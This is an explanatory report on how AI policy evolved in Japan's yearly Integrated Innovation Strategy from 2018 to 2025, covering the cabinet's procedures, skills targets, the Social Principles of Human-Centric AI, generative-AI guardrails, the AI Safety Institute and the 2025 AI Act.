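# AI in Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategy, 2018 to 2025

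## What is the Integrated Innovation Strategy, and where does AI appear in it?

The Integrated Innovation Strategy (統合イノベーション戦略) is the Japanese government's plan for science, technology and innovation. The cabinet has adopted a new edition every year since 2018, usually in June. Each edition covers all of research policy, from university finance to rockets and fusion energy, so AI is one subject among many. The government itself uses the English name, for example in the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020 (Summary) (Tentative Version)* (2020).

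The yearly strategy sits under a longer plan, which the government renews every five years. The longer plan was officially called the Science and Technology Basic Plan (科学技術基本計画) until the sixth plan, of March 2021, added "innovation" to the name (科学技術・イノベーション基本計画). This report calls it the Science Basic Plan. Under the official definition in the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略2025（概要）* (2025), a short set of slides on the 2025 edition, the basic plan sets the direction and the yearly strategy selects the measures that deserve particular weight in the coming year. The 2018 to 2020 editions fall under the fifth basic plan, and the 2021 to 2025 editions fall under the sixth.

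The fifth plan, of January 2016, introduced Society 5.0, an aim that recurs in every edition. The name marks it as the successor to the societies of hunting, farming, industry and information. A footnote in the first edition, the Cabinet of Japan's *統合イノベーション戦略* (2018), gives two definitions. The 2016 definition describes a society in which people receive the goods and services they need, when they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The 2017 definition adds a method, joining cyberspace closely to physical space, and calls the outcome a "human-centred society". In practice this means collecting data from places such as factories, hospitals and farms, analysing it, and using the results to run machines and services. AI does much of the analysing, which is why it had a place in the strategy from the start. In the Cabinet of Japan's *統合イノベーション戦略 2020* (2020), ministers conceded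 that the pandemic had shown how far behind the country was, both in going digital and in reaching Society 5.0.

### Why the government replaced its earlier yearly strategy

From 2013 to 2017, Japan's yearly plan was called the Comprehensive Strategy on Science, Technology and Innovation (科学技術イノベーション総合戦略). The cabinet gave two main reasons for replacing it in 2018.

One was that existing policy could not keep up. The 2018 edition came at the midpoint of the fifth basic plan, and ministers used it to review progress. They found advances in many fields but did not consider the results satisfactory, and concluded that the plan would miss its original targets without a fundamental change of strategy. Abroad, they saw "disruptive innovation", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for new technology that overturns existing lines of business instead of extending them. They pointed to large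 internet platforms moving into cars, medicine and farming, and to open rivalry between states over technology. At home, labour productivity was the lowest in the G7.

The other reason was fragmentation. Information technology, intellectual property, health, space and the oceans each had a separate headquarters with its own ministers and staff. Alongside these was the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which steers science policy. The cabinet's 2018 edition gives an example of the harm. Some fields had begun to build platforms for sharing their own data, but nobody had started on a platform to link the fields, and the cabinet blamed weak central direction. In July 2018 it set up a council of ministers to fix this, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議, hereafter the Promotion Council). The council sits under the Chief Cabinet Secretary,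 who runs the cabinet's secretariat and is the government's chief spokesman.

Two outside experts told ministers that autumn that the government's AI policy lacked coordination, according to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *第２回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事録* (2018). Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the government's new expert panel on AI, said that Japan was behind on every front, and that the ministries' uncoordinated responses were one cause. Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, said the panel had been surprised to find that nobody was designing AI policy as a whole. Both men were there to argue for stronger central coordination, so they were not neutral, but the cabinet had reached much the same view of the government's organisation three months earlier.

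The strategy departed less from earlier policy than its new name suggests, and the biggest change was in coordination. A footnote in the 2018 edition explains that the new strategy serves as the yearly strategy that the fifth basic plan already required. The cabinet also promised to continue earlier policies that the new text did not mention.

### How an edition is made

The basic plan sets the aims for five years. Officials in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on matters that cut across ministries, then draft each year's strategy. For the 2018 edition, they held "policy discussions" (政策討議) on the key fields with expert members of CSTI, outside specialists and senior ministry officials. Since April 2021, a permanent office, the Secretariat for Science, Technology and Innovation Policy (科学技術・イノベーション推進事務局), has drafted the strategy as well as the basic plan.

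The draft goes to the Promotion Council and to CSTI. The prime minister chairs CSTI, whose members include researchers and business people as well as ministers. The Chief Cabinet Secretary chairs the Promotion Council, which has only ministers as members but can invite experts to speak. A chart in the Cabinet Office's *政府全体の技術戦略について* (2019) puts the Promotion Council above CSTI and the specialist headquarters, with a team of senior officials in between. An adviser to the prime minister led that team at the time.

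The papers from 2020 show the last steps most clearly. The Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2020（素案）* (2020), a draft among the Promotion Council's papers, already has the words "cabinet decision" on its cover, with the day in July left blank. Its contents list closely matches the final one, although the final text is slightly longer and some headings are reworded. On 16 July Prime Minister Shinzo Abe formally asked CSTI, which he also chaired, to examine the strategy. The request, the Cabinet Office's *諮問第24号「統合イノベーション戦略2020について」* (2020), was made under Article 26 of the Act for Establishment of the Cabinet Office. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 17 July.

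A single day leaves little time to rewrite a document of more than 170 pages. The ministers' meetings are also short. The Promotion Council's September 2018 session lasted 18 minutes, and the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *第１０回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2021) records a 20-minute meeting in June 2021, with the yearly strategy first on the agenda. Most of the bargaining over an edition's commitments must therefore happen earlier, among officials and in the expert meetings, before ministers formally approve the result.

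### Cabinet decisions and council decisions

The cabinet adopts the yearly strategy, though readers often attribute it to the Promotion Council because the two share a name. The Council coordinates work on the strategy and separately adopts its own strategies for single fields.

On 11 June 2021, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council discussed that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy and adopted *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), a follow-up to its AI Strategy 2019. The cabinet adopted the yearly strategy a week later. The cover of the AI strategy is marked 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議決定 ("decision of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council"), while the covers of the yearly editions are marked 閣議決定 ("cabinet decision").

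Official Japanese texts put the deciding body in brackets after a strategy's title, so readers can tell from a citation who adopted it. In the Cabinet of Japan's *統合イノベーション戦略 2019* (2019), the brackets show that AI Strategy 2019, the biotechnology strategy of the same month and the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" were all council decisions. The Promotion Council also adopted new strategies for fusion energy and for materials on 4 June 2025, and the cabinet cited both two days later in that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy. The AI Basic Plan of December 2025 differs because a statute requires it and the cabinet itself adopted it.

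Cabinet decisions and Promotion Council decisions differ in standing, even though much the same ministers sit in both bodies. A cabinet decision is an act of the government as a whole, while a council decision is an agreement among the council's members, who do not include the prime minister.

### What a cabinet decision binds

By long custom, Japan's cabinet makes decisions unanimously, and it is collectively responsible to the Diet, the country's parliament. Under Article 6 of the Cabinet Act, the prime minister directs the ministries based on policies the cabinet has decided. A ministry listed beside a measure in the yearly strategy has therefore accepted the task, and the prime minister can hold it to that commitment. The cabinet's 2018 decision was a single sentence establishing the strategy "as in the attachment", and the attachment was the whole document.

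The strategy is a cabinet decision, not a law, so it creates no duties for companies, universities or citizens, and a later cabinet can change it. If a measure needs new legislation, the cabinet can only promise a bill. For example, in the 2019 edition the cabinet planned a new coordinating post in its secretariat and promised to consider creating a single office to replace several existing ones. The post existed by July 2019. The permanent office required an amendment to the Act for Establishment of the Cabinet Office, which the Diet passed in June 2020, and it opened in April 2021.

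The strategy is also not a budget. Ministries request money each year, the cabinet compiles the budget and the Diet votes on it. The strategy had not by itself changed the usual practice of each ministry securing its own budget, and at the Promotion Council in September 2018 the science minister, Masaji Matsuyama, said that ministries would have to go beyond it.

The sixth basic plan set five-year targets of about 30 trillion yen for public research spending and about 120 trillion yen for public and private research spending combined. According to the Cabinet of Japan's *統合イノベーション戦略 2025* (2025), public spending had reached about 40 trillion yen, including the budget for fiscal year 2025. The combined total had hit a record but was still running below its target. The government could increase its own spending with the Diet's consent, but it could not order companies to do the same.

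### Finding AI in an edition

Two layouts cover most of what a reader needs.

The 2018 edition has six chapters. The first is a general survey. The next four cover, in turn, the "source" of knowledge (mainly data), its creation, its use in society, and its spread abroad. Chapter 6 covers priority fields, starting with AI on pages 55 to 61. The cabinet explained in a footnote that it had picked AI for detailed treatment because Japan had a national strategy for the field but no plan for carrying it out.

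The AI section opens with a box that sets out the vision (目指すべき将来像), the goals (目標), and the main problems and future direction. The text after the box explains why AI matters and describes the current state. It then lists measures under four headings: training people, developing technology, ethics and social acceptance, and a separate action plan for AI. A goal may lie many years ahead, such as basic IT literacy for every school leaver by 2032, while a measure is a task for named ministries.

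The names, usually shortened to one character each, appear in heavy brackets at the end of a paragraph that is marked with a circle (○) and describes the task in general terms. If the task has several parts, the individual measures are listed below the brackets. For example, the entry on drafting principles for human-centred AI ends with 【科技、総、文、厚、経、国】, which stands for the Cabinet Office's science bureau and the ministries of internal affairs, education, health, economy and land. The document ends with a key to the abbreviations.

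In 2019 and 2020 the cabinet kept this structure but added a short statement of priorities at the front, so AI appears twice, briefly near the beginning and at length in the chapter on fields. In the second part of the 2019 edition, bold italics mark any goal that is new or differs from the year before.

The 2025 edition has a 25-page policy text, which sets out the government's priorities, and a much longer annex, which contains most of the detailed measures. AI is the first priority field in the policy text (pages 1 to 4), with subheadings for research, computing facilities, use, proper conduct, people, studies of AI's effects and international cooperation. The annex groups its measures under the headings of the sixth basic plan. Its section on AI (pages 137 to 146) is the longest of nine on individual fields.

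In both layouts, AI also appears outside its own section. The 2018 edition's chapter on data sets a goal for AI analysis of shared data. The 2025 edition covers AI for scientific research under research strength, and robots that learn and act for themselves under long-term research programmes. Searching the whole text for ＡＩ, in the full-width letters these documents mostly use, finds passages that the contents page does not show.

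| Edition | Adopted | Prime minister | Title and place of the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 June 2018 | Shinzo Abe | "AI technology" (ＡＩ技術), chapter 6, section 1, pp. 55–61 |
| 2019 | 21 June 2019 | Shinzo Abe | "AI technology", Part II, chapter 5, section 1, pp. 75–78; short version in Part I, section 8, pp. 12–13 |
| 2020 | 17 July 2020 | Shinzo Abe | "AI technology", Part III, chapter 5, section 1, pp. 117–121; short version in Part I, section 4, p. 16 |
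| 2021 | 18 June 2021 | Yoshihide Suga | Within the strategies for individual fields (官民連携による分野別戦略) |
| 2022 | 3 June 2022 | Fumio Kishida | Within "strategic promotion of advanced science and technology" (先端科学技術の戦略的な推進) |
| 2023 | 9 June 2023 | Fumio Kishida | Within "strategic promotion of advanced science and technology" |
| 2024 | 4 June 2024 | Fumio Kishida | "Strengthening competitiveness and ensuring safety and security in AI" (ＡＩ分野の競争力強化と安全・安心の確保), one of three headline policies |
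| 2025 | 6 June 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | "Promoting AI innovation while responding to risks" (ＡＩイノベーション促進とリスク対応の両立), pp. 1–4; "AI technology", annex, section 4(1), pp. 137–146 |

The table's dates for the 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025 editions come from their covers. The dates for the 2021 to 2024 editions are the ones government papers usually cite, and the headings for those years follow the Cabinet Office's overview of the sixth plan period.

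## What did the editions of 2018 to 2022 ask for?

The 2018 edition contains the government's fullest early account of what it wanted from AI, and the cabinet revised that account over the next four years. In the 2018 edition, the cabinet judged that Japan trailed the United States and China at every stage from research to everyday use, with fewer research papers and slower adoption by business. It proposed to train far more people, develop technology with others instead of alone, and win public acceptance.

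Ministers wanted AI above all because Japan, the first country to age on such a scale, was running short of workers. They thought AI would soon do most routine labour and support most mental work. They presented this as a way to make up for the shrinking workforce, though elsewhere the same forecast might have raised fears of unemployment. They also expected AI to create good new jobs, and the AI section does not mention people losing old ones.

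### Training people on a new scale

Skills take up the largest part of the 2018 section. In 2016 the economy ministry forecast that by 2020 Japan would be short about 300,000 IT workers, and about 50,000 "advanced" ones, meaning specialists in AI, big data or connected devices. The cabinet pointed to a poor understanding of AI and IT, and to rigid pay and personnel systems that kept people from changing jobs. It also admitted that many of the ministries' training schemes had no target for the number of people trained.

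It therefore set two targets for 2025. Japan should have a system able to train and hire tens of thousands of advanced specialists a year, compared with 6,000 to 7,000 at the time, and hundreds of thousands of IT workers in general, compared with tens of thousands. The Cabinet Office estimated both starting figures, the first by asking the ministries. A comparison with the United States helps explain the size of the second target. IT workers made up 1.8% of Japan's workforce and 3% of America's, and Japan would have needed about 700,000 more to match the American share.

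Officials also broke the targets down by level of skill, with names that recall the craft trades. They described the yearly numbers as ideals.

| Level | Who belongs to it | People per year by 2025 | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and master (トップ・棟梁) | World-class researchers, and people able to lead an industry or a business | Tens to hundreds | Research projects, grants for young researchers, data science courses for people with doctorates |
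| Independent (独り立ち) | People who can do advanced analysis on their own initiative | Thousands | Courses for working adults |
| Apprentice (見習い) | People with basic skills in AI, big data or connected devices | Tens of thousands | Practical university courses, data science in engineering degrees, private AI exams |
| General IT | People with basic skills in ordinary IT | Hundreds of thousands | A standard data science curriculum for all university students, job training |

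The "advanced" specialists include all of the first three levels, so nearly all of them would have been apprentices with basic skills. Only a few thousand a year would have been able to tackle a hard problem alone. The target was less ambitious than it sounds, but it was still at least three times what Japan was achieving.

The government planned to amend the standards for universities so that engineering students could combine their main subject with a second one, such as data science. Six universities, including Tokyo and Kyoto, would develop the standard curriculum and share teaching materials with other universities. Ministers promised to merge or abolish schemes with weak or unknown results. They would also ask companies to hire people who had finished the courses, and then survey those companies on the results. This was sensible, since extra graduates would achieve little if employers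 did not want them.

The goal for the general public was for every school leaver to have IT literacy by 2032. This meant being able to use AI, including basic programming and the mathematics needed to handle data. The cabinet called these skills the new "reading, writing and abacus", after the traditional basics of Japanese schooling. The target year was probably 2032 because a new national curriculum was due to start in 2020, and a child who entered primary school that year would finish high school twelve years later.

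### Bets on data and on AI's weak points

American companies had led the recent advances in AI by collecting and using huge amounts of data from the internet. Japan had no platform company of that size. But the large platforms had not yet collected much of the data from physical places such as factories, farms and hospitals. Japan had good workplaces of this kind, and the cabinet thought the country might gain an overwhelming advantage if it could collect and use their data. It was more cautious about whether there was still time, reporting only that some people thought the contest had barely begun.

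The government wanted AI in use by 2022 in the fields where Japan held such data. It planned an "AI hospital" to improve diagnosis and treatment, a food supply chain that matched production to demand, and a system for sharing information in disasters. Speech translation was due in time for the Tokyo Olympics, then planned for 2020, and self-navigating ships were due by 2025. The government also wanted building sites to be 20% more productive by fiscal year 2025.

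The cabinet also wanted to combine AI with hardware and other technology in which Japan was already strong. It gave industrial robots, endoscopes, new materials and regenerative medicine as examples, and promised to choose the projects by March 2019.

The cabinet also wanted AI that could learn from small amounts of good data and explain cause and effect. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, trains a many-layered network on large numbers of examples and struggles to explain causes. Both of the abilities the cabinet wanted would have suited its focus on physical workplaces, because a factory may have only a few pictures of a rare defect, and a doctor needs reasons for a diagnosis.

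Ministers wanted Japan to give up the habit of building everything itself (自前主義). They wanted researchers and companies to adopt the best technology from the leading countries and use it to make up for Japan's weaknesses.

The plan depended heavily on linking data held in separate places. The cabinet allowed three years to build a platform for this and five to bring it into full operation. It expected AI to be able to analyse the linked data within the same five years.

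### Risk as a question of public acceptance

The 2018 section covers risk only briefly. Ministers wrote that AI might bring various risks along with great benefits, but did not specify the risks. In the survey at the front of the edition, they reported a view that weak public trust in areas such as privacy, genetic testing and AI was keeping new technology out of use. Their reason to act was therefore largely practical, as they expected people to accept AI more readily, and its use to spread, if the government reduced the risks.

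As a remedy, the cabinet called for a set of basic principles, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (人間中心のＡＩ社会原則), by March 2019. It wanted to raise acceptance at home and have Japan lead the international debate in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. The drafters were to consult earlier work by an expert conference at the internal affairs ministry and by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

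The Promotion Council adopted the principles on schedule in March 2019. They are based on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles cover human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. They create no legal duties. The text was meant to build acceptance, so some principles limit AI and others promote it.

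In June 2019, at a summit Japan chaired in Osaka, the G20 leaders attached AI principles to their declaration. The 2020 edition mentions these principles together with Japan's own text. The G20 took its wording from principles the OECD had adopted in May, so the order of events alone does not show how much influence Japan's text had.

### 2019: AI as a base technology, with new targets

In the 2018 edition, AI was the first of five priority fields, along with biotechnology, energy, security and farming. A year later, the Cabinet singled out AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as base technologies that affect all of science and innovation. The government now expected every other field to need AI, and wanted to spread it through industry, the regions and its own offices.

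In 2019 the cabinet also replaced its 2018 training targets with those of AI Strategy 2019, issued ten days earlier. Under the new targets, by 2025 all of the roughly one million pupils who leave high school each year would learn the basics of mathematics, data science and AI. About 250,000 people a year would learn to apply AI in their own field, and about 2,000 would be able to innovate with it at a world level, including 100 in the top class. Another million working adults a year would take courses.

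In 2018 the cabinet's targets were for more IT workers, whereas in 2019 they were for people in any profession who could use AI, such as nurses or civil engineers who can analyse data. The cabinet also brought the target date for basic literacy forward from 2032 to 2025, although the subject matter was slightly different.

The section no longer included the goals of learning from small amounts of data and explaining causes. Instead, ministers promised a core research programme and a reform of the main public AI research centres, which would become the hub of a network with universities. The five fields now listed for using AI were health and care, farming, disaster protection, transport and logistics, and regional revival through "smart cities". Manufacturing, one of the examples in 2018, was missing, which is odd given how much the cabinet had hoped for from factory data.

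Ministers also listed more ways in which Japan was behind, adding training, data linking and start-up support to research papers and business adoption. They still reported the view that the competition had barely begun.

The editions became more specific about risk, mostly outside the AI section. In the opening survey, they listed state surveillance, cyberattacks, loss of privacy and growing prejudice as harms of uncontrolled digital change. They also described public unease about how science might affect jobs, discrimination, conflict and human dignity, and cited the Social Principles as the government's response on AI. In the security section, they named AI as a technology that deserved money and people to protect the country.

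### 2020: a pandemic, and the first plans for AI governance

Covid-19 dominates the 2020 edition, but the AI section does not mention it. In the opening survey, the Cabinet of Japan wrote that research combining big data with supercomputers and AI might have an enormous impact, and that Japan was well placed because its Fugaku supercomputer had just come first in four world rankings. In a separate draft review of AI Strategy 2019, dated 22 June 2020, it called for using AI, big data and connected devices as effectively as possible in response to the virus and the new ways of living that would follow.

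The training targets stayed the same. The cabinet added materials to AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as a fourth base technology, and restored manufacturing as a sixth field for using AI. New measures included developing AI that could help pass on the unwritten know-how of experienced factory workers, giving pupils more chances to use computers in class, certifying good university courses in AI, and letting small local governments share the cost of AI systems.

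The more lasting change concerned trust. Ministers now wrote that progress in using AI would depend on how Japan ensured fairness, transparency and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its result). They planned research into explainable, safe and fair AI. They also promised to study "AI governance" for Japan, including regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, to apply the Social Principles.

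This went well beyond writing principles, but the purpose had hardly changed. The study was to look for rules that would strengthen Japanese industry and raise public acceptance. In 2019 the cabinet had planned to build an international framework for AI principles with several countries. In 2020 it wrote that such a framework existed, probably meaning the Global Partnership on AI, which Japan had helped to found that June. The cabinet also said it would lead the discussion on putting the principles into practice.

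In the section, ministers no longer reported the view that the contest had barely begun. They wrote instead that Japan's efforts had only just started while other countries were moving ahead.

### 2021 and 2022: a shorter section and a harder rivalry

Under the sixth Science Basic Plan, officials were to track indicators for each of the plan's goals and change policies that were not working. The draft of the 2021 edition that the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council discussed that June still lists AI first among the base technologies. But the AI section is shorter than the year before, when it filled five pages. It starts on page 98, and the biotechnology section starts on page 99. Much of the detail was now in AI Strategy 2021.

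AI also comes up in other parts of the draft, often in connection with security. Officials wrote that countries had come to see AI, quantum technology and advanced chips as important to their security and were spending heavily to keep them within their borders. China planned to raise its research spending by more than 7% a year. In response, the draft includes plans for a new think tank on technologies that matter for security and a new project to bring such technologies into use, with AI among the fields. It also includes plans for joint research on AI with the United States and other countries.

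The June 2021 strategy discussed the AI regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April, including its approach of basing the rules on the level of risk. The same passage, on data strategy, said Japan had to admit that it was behind the American internet giants and GAIA-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure, in building the platforms needed for AI and for linking data. In 2018, the cabinet had counted on data from Japanese workplaces, but three years later Japan still lacked the means to use it on a large scale.

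The government also planned to revise its separate strategies for AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, according to JST's *The Japanese government formulates the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2021* (2021), a news item from Japan's main public agency for funding research. The AI strategy had by then gained a new goal, numbered zero, on protecting lives and property in pandemics and major disasters, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022).

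The 2022 edition moved AI under a broader heading on advanced science and technology. The Promotion Council had adopted AI Strategy 2022 that April. A Cabinet Office draft of that strategy put imminent crises and the practical use of AI ahead of continuing work on training and research, which had come first in 2018.

### What became of the 2018 training targets

The 2018 targets are hard to check against later figures, partly because of their wording. The cabinet asked for a system able to train and hire a certain number of people, so offering enough courses might count as success even if many places stayed empty. A year later, the cabinet replaced these targets with new ones for different groups of people, and officials then measured progress against the new targets.

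Their reviews mostly count measures. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021) reports that 154 of the 171 measures due by March 2021 were on schedule, but that people could not yet fully feel the effects. A ministry can finish a curriculum on time before many students have taken it. An early draft of the next strategy, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, is more positive about education and says that schools and companies had widely introduced courses in AI and data science. But it repeats that the effects, including those on skills, were not yet clear. None of this shows whether Japan reached the 2018 numbers.

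Progress towards basic literacy is easier to see. In the 2020 edition, the cabinet said it would consider adding "Information I", a high school subject that includes programming and data, to the common university entrance test. The test has included the subject since January 2025, which gives pupils applying to university a strong reason to study it. The cabinet's goal also covered pupils with other plans, who have less reason to study it.

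## How did generative AI and safety change the editions of 2023 to 2025?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. The cabinet adopted the next edition of its strategy about six months later. That edition, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2023* (2023), noted reports that the chatbot had reached 100 million users faster than any service before it, and described it as showing the first signs of wide social change.

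The cabinet kept the Social Principles of 2019 and AI Strategy 2022 as the foundation of its policy. It set up a panel of experts, the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), to deal with new developments. The panel finished a paper on the main issues on 26 May 2023, and the cabinet based the 2023 edition's AI passage on it two weeks later.

### 2023: guardrails, and AI made in Japan

In 2018 ministers had written only that AI might bring various risks, but now they gave examples. Users might not know what data a system was processing, or how. A chatbot might give wrong answers or leak confidential information, and criminals might use it. Ministers also listed privacy breaches, false information that could unsettle society, more skilful cyberattacks and copyright infringement. They worried that pupils would hand in AI-written homework and become less creative, and planned to issue guidelines for schools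 before the summer.

Another concern was Japan's dependence on foreign companies. The largest developers might extend their lead because generative AI improves with more data and computing power, and foreign suppliers might one day stop supplying Japan. In a passage on data, ministers also warned that AI trained on little material about Japan would perform worse on Japanese matters, harming the public and industry.

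The cabinet called for "guardrails" (ガードレール) against the risks. Officials would sort the risks and responses by who had to act: developers, companies offering AI services, or users. For the time being, the government would urge developers and providers to obey existing laws and guidelines, and it did not promise a new law. It would also look into new technology, such as AI that suppresses improper output from other AI.

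Japan planned to decide on further measures in step with the G7, which it chaired in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, under which ministers were to discuss generative AI and report back by the end of the year. In their *Joint Statement* (2023) on the process, issued in October, the leaders stressed both the promise of advanced AI and the need to manage its risks. In December they endorsed the results, including guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers.

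Much of the 2023 passage is about developing generative AI in Japan. The cabinet described computing power and data as the infrastructure for this and promised more of both. It planned to give Japanese companies and universities access to data held by public bodies, and to look for ways to power data centres with renewable energy. It also said it would respect market principles as far as possible, so the state would support developers rather than build the models itself.

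The Cabinet of Japan described the first results in its 2024 white paper on science. Only 0.11% of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in Japanese. In February 2024 the economy ministry chose seven developers, including the University of Tokyo and the start-up Sakana AI, and began securing computing power for them and paying part of the cost. A public research institute had already let developers reserve up to 640 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, for up to 60 days. One team used this scheme to build Swallow, an open model that improves on the Japanese of a model from the American company Meta.

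### 2024: competitiveness and safety in one title

AI became a main priority of the strategy in 2024. *統合イノベーション戦略2024の基本的な考え方* (2024), the Cabinet Office's overview of that edition, lists three "strengthening measures" (強化方策) for the whole government: a joint strategy for important technologies, closer work with other countries, and "strengthening competitiveness and ensuring safety and security in AI". AI was the only field with its own measure.

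The full text of that measure is in the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋* (2024). Ministers compared generative AI to the internet in importance. They accepted that American companies led in large general-purpose models, and said Japan was following while also working on small, efficient models and ways to combine several models. They wanted a cycle in which the government kept risks down and innovation sped up. They wrote that safety rules were necessary for innovation too. The reasoning was similar in 2018, when the cabinet hoped that lower risk would make the public more willing to accept AI.

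Two months earlier, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) had used the same pairing, with a chapter on competitiveness and another on safety. The competitiveness chapter has sections on use, research and infrastructure, and the safety chapter has sections on governance, false information, further safety work and copyright. The cabinet's subheadings are almost the same, with one added on people and a separate part on international cooperation. The party's paper probably shaped the edition's layout, although officials may have helped with both.

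The first of the three parts, innovation, covers research, use, infrastructure and people. The government would supply good Japanese data, make computing power available to a wide range of developers, and start work on a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. It would develop robots that could cope with changing surroundings, partly to relieve the labour shortage. It also promised to explain how the laws on privacy, copyright and particular industries apply to AI, so that developers and users would not hold back for fear of breaking them.

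The second part, safety, rests on voluntary action. In April 2024 the internal affairs and economy ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン), which cover all companies that develop, provide or use AI. The cabinet based its approach on these guidelines because it thought they could keep up with rapid change, and it promised to spread them to more industries.

It also ordered the first step towards legislation. That summer, a new study group under the AI Strategy Council would begin considering what system of rules Japan needed, taking account of the risks and of guidelines and binding laws abroad. The cabinet left open whether there would be a law. Ministries would consider whether existing rules needed changing in medicine, self-driving vehicles and finance, where AI could do the most harm.

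The AI Safety Institute (AISI) appears in the strategy for the first time. The government had founded it in February 2024, after Britain and the United States set up similar bodies. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The cabinet called AISI the central body for AI safety and asked it to train and recruit specialists and gather advanced technical knowledge. A committee of ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, would pass government policy on to AISI and receive reports on its plans and results. The passage does not give AISI the power to demand access to a company's model or stop the model's release.

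Ministers treated hallucination, in which a model invents facts and presents them convincingly, as a research problem, and backed work on systems that draw on outside knowledge. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The Cabinet expected this to reduce invented answers and make it clearer what an answer is based on. The method doesn't eliminate hallucination, because it depends on finding the right documents.

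The cabinet planned to counter false information by supporting fact-checking, public education and technology for recognising AI-generated material, and to consider changing the rules. The measures covered false information from any source, including fraudulent social media advertisements that impersonate other people. Ministers also promised more work on intellectual property, including the faces and voices of actors.

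The third part, on international cooperation, mostly concerns the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 had agreed on the process's principles and code of conduct, and Japan wanted more countries and companies to put them into practice. It planned to encourage this through the Friends Group, made up of supporters from beyond the G7. It also planned a network linking AISI with its counterparts abroad.

### 2025: seven headings and a new law

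The Diet passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and the cabinet adopted the strategy's 2025 edition nine days later. Between those dates, the AI Strategy Council discussed a draft of its passage on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, called the passage the groundwork for the AI Basic Plan that the new law required.

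The layout of the 2025 edition reflects that purpose. The second chapter of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) has seven articles on basic measures, and the 2025 edition has seven headings in nearly the same order.

| Heading in the 2025 edition | Article of the AI Act | Examples of measures |
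|---|---|---|
| 1. Research and development | 11 | Robots, AI chips, a successor to Fugaku |
| 2. Facilities and shared use | 12 | Computing power, data centres, Japanese data |
| 3. Use of AI | None in this chapter | AI in health care, farming, security and local government |
| 4. Proper conduct | 13 | Guidelines, AISI, action on false information |
| 5. People and education | 14 and 15 | Young researchers, AI skills for the public |
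| 6. Surveys and research | 16 | Information on large companies, guidance when AI infringes rights |
| 7. International cooperation | 17 | Hiroshima AI Process, technical standards |

The cabinet merged the articles on people and education and added a heading on use, which the law covers in its opening chapter. For example, Article 7 encourages companies to use AI to improve their work and create new industries, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*.

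In the 2025 edition, the Cabinet of Japan expected AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to become common. It also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might be possible. It therefore called for research on how people and AI can work together safely, and on who is responsible after an accident.

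Ministers intended to promote agents before these questions were answered. Under the heading on use, they promised in the same sentence to study liability and to encourage companies to develop and adopt agents. They would also consider using agents in government. Clear liability rules might help adoption, since a company may hesitate to use an agent without knowing who would pay for a mistake. But if agents spread before the rules are clear, the courts may have to settle early cases under rules written for other kinds of product.

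The section on robots is the strongest link with 2018. It covers "physical AI" (フィジカルAI), which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as a robot does. The cabinet wanted general-purpose robots and the models to run them. For training, it planned simulations, artificial data and the processors to generate virtual spaces, because a robot can practise a task far more often in a simulation than in a real factory. At the June meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said Japan was competitive in robotics and that robots could ease the labour shortage. Ministers had argued much the same about factories, farms and hospitals in 2018, before generative AI existed as a mass product.

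**Computing power.** The plan for Fugaku's successor had advanced from starting development to having the machine in operation by about 2030. The cabinet wanted it to perform well on AI and serve scientific research. The cabinet also planned to build data centres faster by coordinating power and communications networks.

**Information on large technology companies.** The state would regularly collect information on the safety measures of "Big Tech" and on how important industries and infrastructure used AI. Ministers did not say how often, or what the companies would have to disclose. At the June meeting, Hideto Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister for internal affairs, suggested drawing on the reports that developers had been able to submit since February 2025 on how they followed the Hiroshima code of conduct. He thought this would spare companies extra work. It would also take little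 time or money, but the government would rely partly on the companies' own accounts.

If someone infringed people's rights by developing or using AI for an improper purpose or in an improper way, the state would analyse the case and consider countermeasures. It could then give guidance and advice, or inform the public. Businesses must cooperate with government measures under the AI law, according to the Cabinet Office's one-page outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*. The law has no penalties, but Chambers says the government can publish the name of a business that breaks its obligations.

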